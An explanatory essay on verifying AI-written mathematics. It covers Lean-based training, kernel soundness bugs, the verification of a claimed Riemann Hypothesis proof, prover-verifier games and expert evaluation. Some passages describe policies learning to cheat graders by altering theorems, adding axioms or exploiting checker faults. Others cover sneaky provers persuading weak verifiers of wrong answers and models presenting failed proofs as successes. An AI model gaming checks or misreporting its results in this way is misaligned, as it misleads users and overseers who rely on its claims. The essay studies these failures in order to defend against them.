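None of these requires a fault in Lean, which correctly checks the file it receives. The mistake is to treat any file that compiles as a solution to the original problem. On hard theorems, GRPO can quickly make files that compile without solving the problem more common, because it gives the largest advantages to rare successes.

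To fix this, the LongCat team used a separate program that parses the original statement and the submitted code into syntax trees and requires the theorem to be the same in both. When labelling their data, Milikic and colleagues similarly rejected files with forbidden constructs and counted a proof of the wrong theorem as invalid.

Such checks belong in the reward from the start of training. If a developer adds them only at the final evaluation, the reported scores may be right, but the policy will have learned to cheat during training.

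### The kernel faults of July 2026

A fault in the kernel is more serious, because Lean can then accept a false theorem even when the formal statement matches the intended claim. Lean's developers fixed two such faults within a week in July 2026. In both, the danger came from a malicious meta program, which is code inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file.

Patrick Hulin found one fault with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (22 July 2026). Exploiting it required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be deceptive.

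The other fault did affect comparator. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (28 July 2026), it came from the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, a way of defining one kind of object in terms of others. Part of a definition could bypass the type checker, which made it possible to prove any theorem at all.

Ramana Kumar had demonstrated this publicly on 25 July with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, always leads to 1. Kumar's file, produced with AI assistance, contained no placeholder for a missing proof, but the disproof was invalid because it depended on the kernel fault. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's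 developers published a fix an hour later.

Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as checked. The security company traced the problem to a low-level text-handling function. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of 4.34.0.

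These cases strengthen the argument for checking a proof with several programs. Lean can export a finished proof as plain data, which other checkers can read without running the original file. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in a version written in another programming language. The checker nanoda, for example, did not have the bug behind the Collatz file.

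However, an attacker can fool several checkers even if they do not share a fault. Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel fault and an unrelated fault in nanoda, which its developers had only recently fixed. Extra checkers therefore protect well against accidental exploits, because a policy that stumbles on one fault is unlikely to stumble on another in the same proof, but they protect less well against someone who searches each checker for a weakness.

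Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, argues that the real solution is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He wrote one, called con-leche, after the July faults. The number of ordinary checkers has also grown, and a public comparison site now lists 36. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The hacking in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* is consistent with this, since changing a theorem or adding an axiom doesn't require a bug.

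People disagree about how long that will last. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, notes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz file, including the AI model Claude, could see that it cheated. But the author offers to bet that within a year, an incorrect proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

A developer can apply the same precautions to training by using a second checker to recheck a sample of accepted proofs and every accepted proof of an unusually hard theorem. This should not take long, since nanoda checked the largest proof so far in less than 28 minutes.

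### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

That proof appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the Riemann zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no version written for people to read.

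Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean could not confirm that the formal claim was the Riemann Hypothesis, and expected the review to take weeks. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

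| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann Hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, and both found a match |
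| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including two with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem |

Using the statement already in Mathlib removed much of the risk of mistranslation. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that produced the statement more than a year before this proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Many experts have also read it, which is rare for the formal statement of a training problem.

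Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in one set of checks all 175,187 modules compiled and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that had helped to find the proof. The shared model family matters little, because ordinary checking programs produced the results and other people reproduced them.

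The code used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the fault that Trail of Bits found. That fault should not affect the conclusion either, since the independent checkers worked from the exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that malicious code in the original files could not have reached those checks.

Mathematicians can therefore be very confident that the theorem is true without yet knowing why. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks no human fully understands the proof. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. Alpöge has acknowledged that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

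## Training for solutions that people can check

Programs can check the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but people cannot yet follow it. Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this problem. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error.

Rewriting solutions can make them more convincing but less legible, meaning that readers judge their correctness less accurately. Suppose readers see equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and accept 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Their verdicts are right 80% of the time. After a model rewrites the solutions in a smoother style, the readers accept 95% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Approval rises from 50% to 70%, but only 75% of the verdicts are now right.

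### Why neither correctness nor clarity is enough

An answer check gives the same reward to every solution with the right answer, whether or not anyone can follow it. Only the KL penalty keeps the writing close to the starting model's style, and developers often make that penalty small. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family in this way on school-level problems like those in GSM8K. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem several ways within one solution. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

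Rewarding only clarity, as scored by a judge, can favor a convincing wrong solution over a clumsy correct one, as in the early experiment where training the model made people worse at catching errors. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by using a small model's score as the whole reward. They continued each round of training until fewer than 20% of the answers were correct, then retrained the small model on the resulting solutions. The small model generally became harder to exploit, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

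### The prover-verifier game

The prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, rewards both correctness and clarity. The verifier is a small model that scores solutions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that score highly, while its opponent, the sneaky prover, tries to write wrong ones that score highly. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, one large model plays both provers, and the prompt tells it which role to play. Each round has three steps.

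1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley-Terry loss and equal numbers of each. A program labels the solutions by their final answers.
2. The prover trains with PPO in both roles, on problems that the verifier has not trained on.
3. The developers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting parameters and begin the next round.

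A trick that worked in one round therefore becomes a training example for the next verifier.

The provers' reward for a solution depends on how far its score is above the average for its problem. Suppose the verifier scores four solutions at 2.0, 1.4, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.9.

| Solution | Reward for correctness alone | Reward for the verifier's score alone | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
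|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 1 | 2.0 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0 | 1.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution with a below-average score gets −1. In this example, the helpful prover loses more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a convincing wrong one, which may explain some of the method's lost accuracy.

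The researchers also tried putting correctness first, with a fixed penalty of −2 whenever a solution's correctness did not match the prover's role, but training went worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of learning to find errors. A very small classifier could tell the provers apart throughout that training. With the reward in the table, it could do so by the end of the first round but was near chance in the last. Di and colleagues' pairs had a similar weakness when the chosen and rejected solutions came from different models.

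Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game reaches equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and accepted, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. But the proof assumes that a prover can write any solution, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also argues that the protocol has important theoretical limitations.

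Training worked when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of its pretraining compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were unreadable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the provers' solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

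### How well people judged the solutions

In the main study, 75 paid trainers gave 15,983 verdicts on whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or take notes. Each trainer saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four trainers whose results were no better than chance. An earlier pilot had ten trainers and a one-minute limit.

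| Source of the solutions | People's accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Reliable | Main |
| Prover trained for correctness alone | Fell during training | Main |
| Helpful prover | Rose over the rounds and finished level with the starting model | Main |
| Sneaky prover | Fell over the rounds | Pilot |
| Prover trained on the verifier's score alone | No significant change over three rounds | Pilot |

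People made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the prover trained for correctness as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers. They also took longer to judge the more optimised solutions correctly. The pilot results are weaker evidence because the trainers saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy.

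The game therefore preserved the starting model's legibility but did not improve it. It also produced only about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone.

The study could overstate the tax for two reasons. The prover trained for correctness wrote longer solutions, which are harder to read in 45 seconds even if each step is clear. The researchers could also have stopped its training earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled way to choose when.

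The labels are also a problem, because the trainers had to judge the whole solution but the study classified solutions as correct or incorrect by their final answers. A trainer who rejected a solution with garbled reasoning that happened to reach the right answer would presumably have been counted as wrong.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone, froze it, and then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid that answer.

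The translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The table gives the translator's reward. A translation is "convincing" if its verifier score is one standard deviation above the average for its group.

| Translation | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a different answer | −2 | −2 |
| Same answer, below-average score | −2 | −2 |
| Same answer, convincing | +1 | −1 |

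The translator cannot earn a reward by correcting the solver, because a different answer incurs a penalty of 2 even when it is right. When the solver is wrong, the reward also gives the translator little incentive to make the error easy to see. Kim and Lee used groups of four translations, in which no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A convincing translation of a wrong solution therefore always loses less reward than an unconvincing one.

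They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested accuracy on 1,024 school-level problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator recovered 34.6 of the 34.7 percentage points of accuracy that the ordinary game lost. This recovery follows almost directly from the design, since a translator that copies the solver's answer 99.8% of the time must be about as accurate as the solver. The baseline was also weak. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its loss.

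Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over two rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong arguments. These signs are encouraging, but a wrong solution can also be short and well structured.

Matching answers is also a narrow kind of faithfulness, because the translator may replace the solver's argument with a different one. This is harmless if the new argument is sound. But when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, a faithful translator has to argue for a false answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the two translators then have the same task. Written proofs need a different test of faithfulness, because every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same conclusion.

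### Harder problems and stronger models

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model helped people at all. The use of school-level problems may have made this easier. The trainers could follow every step and often work out the answer themselves, so both they and the verifier had some independent way to check a solution. A reader of a long research proof may be unable to do either. The failure with the smallest verifier is therefore a reason for concern, because provers keep improving while their human readers stay much the same.

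Nobody seems to have repeated the human study on harder mathematics. The closest evidence comes from tests that again use small models in place of people. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on MATH, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles. They gave weak models the opening part of each correct trace and measured how often these models could finish the problem, which they call transfer utility.

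More accurate models tended to write less legible traces, as measured by transfer utility, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy (81%) and ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception to the trend, ranking first on transfer utility and among the three or four most accurate models (70%).

The same ranking helped predict how well small models could detect errors in mathematics. On MATH problems that most of the 12 models failed, these monitors scored an F1 of 0.80 on Kimi's traces and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that were wrong with the share of wrong traces that the monitors flagged. The relationship disappeared on the science questions once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the monitors lacked the necessary facts. Among correct solutions, three reward models' scores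 were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so training on those scores would do little to make a policy's solutions easier to follow.

A similar measure can serve as a reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a policy's reasoning at a random point and had a smaller model continue it. The policy received one reward if the smaller model reached the right answer and another, with a lower weight, for its own answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 MATH problems, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the smaller model.

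| Test | Before training | Correctness alone | With the transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Here the extra reward raised accuracy. The smaller model's answer also has to be right, so this reward, unlike a verifier's score, cannot directly favour a persuasive wrong solution. But a policy could earn it by stating the answer early without explaining it. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for helping a weaker one need not reduce accuracy. It does not show that people can check the solutions more easily, because it had no sneaky prover and no human readers.

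Stronger models have faced a deceptive prover in at least one test, though without any training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports 198 runs on difficult science questions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer it knew to be wrong. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the answer in 6.1% of runs. The rate was 9.1% when the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. A prover trained against the verifier would probably fool it more often, since Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers found their most effective tricks during training.

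### What expert readers need

Small verifiers may reward a style that helps a hurried reader but not an expert. In one of OpenAI's examples, the starting model solved a problem about three people's ages in two short calculations. After five rounds of the game, the prover first wrote that it would calculate the youngest person's age, then copied that age from the problem. In a long proof, such detail would make the important steps harder to find.

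Tao (2026) says in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting parts. He also warns that a proof can be "too slickly written". In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often marks a place where the author struggled, so readers know to slow down. Polishing can remove these signals and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. If errors tend to occur in the hard steps, this makes the proof harder to check.

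The citations that help an expert read a proof may also differ from those that help a small verifier check it. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), AI systems tend to rebuild arguments from foundations where mathematicians would cite a known result, which may make the proofs less intuitive to human readers. Some training rewards could strengthen this tendency. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 requires a proof to also prove any published result it relies on, which can make an expert read pages of familiar material. The study suggests training on human-written proofs or adding a preference for citations to the reward. A developer who rewards citations would need to check that each cited theorem exists and applies.

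## Measuring whether the trained model is more often correct

Clear writing makes a solution easier to mark, but someone still has to do the marking to find out whether training made the model correct more often. A developer can separate correctness from plausibility by giving both models, before and after training, the same new problems and measuring five things:

- the share of problems with the right final answer
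- the share of those right answers that rest on sound reasoning
- the share of proofs that experts accept without knowing which model wrote them
- how often the automatic grader agrees with the experts
- how often the model presents a failed proof as a success

The first of these takes the least effort but can give the wrong ranking. Suppose a developer compares two models on 200 problems with final answers and 100 that ask for proofs. Model A learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning against the automatic grader in the table, and model B did not.

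| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 150 of 200 (75%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |
| Right answers with sound reasoning | 105 of 150 (70%) | 122 of 136 (90%) |
| Right answer and sound reasoning, out of all problems | 52.5% | 61% |
| Proofs that the automatic grader accepts | 55 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Proofs that experts accept | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Proofs on which the grader and the experts agree | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
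| Failed proofs that the model presents as successful | 63 of 70 (90%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Model A scores higher on final answers and with the automatic grader, but model B scores higher on every measure that depends on sound reasoning. The grader accepts 90% of each model's valid proofs. It accepts 28 of A's 70 invalid proofs but only 12 of B's 60, as one would expect if A had learned which errors the grader misses.

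The last row matters to anyone who uses the model without an expert to check its proofs. If both models also present all their valid proofs as successful, A's claims of success are correct 32% of the time (30 of 93) and B's 57% (40 of 70). A model could score perfectly on this row by never claiming success, so the row has to be reported alongside the number of valid proofs.

Experts should agree on a marking scheme before they see any proofs, then mark the two models' work in random order. The developer should first remove model names and statements of confidence, since a confident closing line can sway a tired marker. If two experts mark some of the proofs independently, how often they agree is the natural standard for judging the grader.

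### Keeping the training grader out of the result

A model's score from the training grader rises both when its proofs improve and when the grader overlooks more of its errors. In the table, these scores put A seven points ahead when it is really ten points behind. Collecting more scores from the same grader would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A grader that was not used in the reward can still lose its independence if the developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 25%, and the developer tests each on its own 200 problems. Each score has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, and the highest score will on average be 4.7 points too high. Training that achieved nothing would then appear to have raised the success rate by almost 5 points. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint first and then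 measuring it on problems not used for training or selection.

Experts should supply this final measurement. Graders from different companies can share blind spots, as they did at IMO 2026.

### How many proofs experts need to mark

A gain of 5 percentage points is typical of the methods in earlier sections, and small tests cannot reliably detect it. If both models attempt the same problems once, the number of problems needed is roughly

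n = 7.85 · (s − g²) / g²

where g is the gain and s is the share of problems on which exactly one of the two models gives a valid proof. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

| Problems on which only one model succeeds (s) | Problems needed to detect a 5-point gain | Proofs to mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 620 |
| 15% | 460 | 930 |
| 25% | 780 | 1,550 |
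| 49% | 1,530 | 3,060 |

The last row applies when the models succeed 40% and 45% of the time and their successes are independent. It also gives the number of problems needed per model when the two are tested on separate sets. Light fine-tuning probably leaves a model solving mostly the same problems as before, so the first two rows are more realistic in that case.

At s = 25%, detecting even the 10-point gap between A and B would take about 190 problems instead of 100. A set of 60 problems could reliably detect only gains of about 17 points or more. On a six-problem olympiad, one extra solution raises the score by about 17 points.

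These numbers assume that experts never make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones at random, a true gain of 5 points appears as only 4 points in their marks, and the errors create extra differences between the models. The number of problems in the third row then rises from 780 to about 1,660.

An automatic grader can reduce the experts' work if it is accurate. The developer has it grade a large set of proofs, asks experts to mark a random part of the set, and corrects the grader's overall pass rate by its average error on the marked proofs. Suppose 30% of 2,000 proofs are valid and experts mark 200. If the grader agrees with the experts 95% of the time and wrongly accepts as many proofs as it wrongly rejects, the corrected estimate is about as precise as 600 expert marks. With the 69% agreement in model A's column, the corrected estimate is slightly less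 precise than the 200 expert marks alone.

A gain measured in one trained model does not show whether a second training run would produce the same gain. Supporting a claim about the training method requires several runs.

### Tests marked by experts

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to mark full solutions instead of final answers, using the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It and other studies found that models with strong final-answer scores could still write proofs with broken logic or unjustified assumptions. The models are now old, but their failures explain why evaluators began to pay for expert marking.

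Several of the same researchers built the Open Proof Corpus, a large public collection of model-written proofs with verdicts from experienced judges. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that released it, reported that language models were approaching human experts at judging proofs, but that writing formal proofs remained a major challenge. The result on judging concerns average agreement, and a grader can agree with experts on most proofs yet miss the kind of error that a particular prover has learned to make.

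Several teams have reported results on IMO-ProofBench, but the scores depend on the grader. DeepSeek used its own experts, whereas Gemini 3 Pro graded QED-Nano's proofs. A single ranking of these scores would therefore reflect differences between the graders as well as between the models.

Hard2Verify, one of the tests on which the *LeanPRM* grader improved, measures graders rather than provers. A developer can use such a test to choose a grader, but a grader's higher score is not evidence that the prover has improved.

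### Proofs of false statements

Asking the model to prove a false statement is a way to measure false claims that takes much less expert time. For the earlier counting problem, the prompt could be "Prove that exactly 34 whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6." The correct response is that there are 33. Any proof the model offers must contain an error, so a marker only has to decide whether the model claimed to have proved the statement.

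BrokenMath, a benchmark from 2025, uses competition problems altered to be false. A similar test suits any model that learned from human preferences, since labellers may favour answers that accept the question's premise. The false statements need to be plausible. The test also needs true statements, because a model that disputed everything would otherwise get full marks. Someone must also check each altered statement, because it may be true.

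### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Final-answer tests remain common because they are easy to run, so it is useful to know how much they overstate correctness. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or extending a pattern at the step the problem was meant to test. They counted exhaustive case analysis and citing a standard theorem as legitimate, so a method could differ from the reference solution without being a shortcut.

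They first had specialists with doctorates check 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry for shortcuts, without showing them which model had written each one. The specialists found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions overall and 45.9% of those in mathematics. A panel of three models then judged 3,528 solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard general test. No model judged its own work, so when one of the three had written a solution, the other two had to agree before the panel flagged a shortcut.

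The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

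GPT-5.5 ranks first on right answers but third once flagged solutions lose credit, while Gemini rises from fifth to second. With about 320 solutions per model, a gap of 3 or 4 points at the top could be chance. Gemini also benefited from the rule for panel members. Its solutions were flagged for a shortcut only if both of two judges agreed, which happens less often than agreement between any two of three.

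Problem difficulty had a larger effect. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. A developer who tests only on easy problems will see almost none of this behaviour.

The panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4% of solutions. This agreement is moderate, since calling every solution clean would have matched the specialists on 65%. Only one specialist labeled each solution, so there is no measure of how often specialists would agree with each other.

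The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that specialists had found and flagged 17% of the solutions they had judged clean. At those error rates, the panel would overstate any true shortcut rate below about 30%, because false alarms on the many clean solutions would outnumber the missed shortcuts. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that all their shortcut rates are lower bounds therefore does not follow for every model. The false alarm rate clearly varies, since the panel flagged so few easy solutions, but the size and direction of the error for each model remain uncertain.

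A shortcut is also not always a mathematical error. In one of the study's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes whose product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so if the calculations were right, the matching product proves that the answer is correct. A developer who wants correct mathematics should give such a solution full credit.

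The answer check was also lenient. It accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference. Taken literally, this rule would accept 32 or 34 in the counting problem.

Ren and colleagues then told models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. On hard mathematics problems, the strictest instructions lowered the share of right answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were right and not flagged fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Shortcuts therefore account for a little over half of the drop in score, and the rest came from losing right answers with apparently sound work. Running a test with and without such instructions is an easy way to see how much a score depends on guessing, but the stricter version can underestimate what a model can derive.

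### Research manuscripts under outside scrutiny

Research problems have no answer key, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether a solution is correct without expert review. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Their reception shows how a model's proofs fare when outside mathematicians read them, but not what any training method contributed, because there is no comparison with a model trained differently.

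OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model's success rate therefore can't be found by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9%, because that figure leaves out correct results that seemed minor and includes published results that may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

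About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits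 an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but they are only the ones in which someone found a fault in the first days. Reading takes much longer. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. He expects acceptance of the results to take time.

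Readers disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some manuscripts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". These opinions are more about readability than correctness, and the readers chose which manuscripts to open.

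A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate. Experts could draw 100 of the 372 groups, excluding those with Lean proofs, and read each one in full. Sampling groups instead of manuscripts matters because one mistake can spread through related papers, as the sign error did. If 8 of the 100 contained a fatal error, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 15%.

Proofs need checking even when their conclusions are true. One of the most prominent claims, made in a manuscript, is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that anyone who proved this would win an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The claim follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, so the Lean proof announced in November shows that it is true, but the manuscript's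 argument may still be invalid, just as a matching final answer does not validate the steps before it.

A Lean proof may not show that the accompanying paper is correct either. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, came with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one. A developer who uses Lean to score written proofs should therefore have someone confirm that the code and the written proof contain the same argument.
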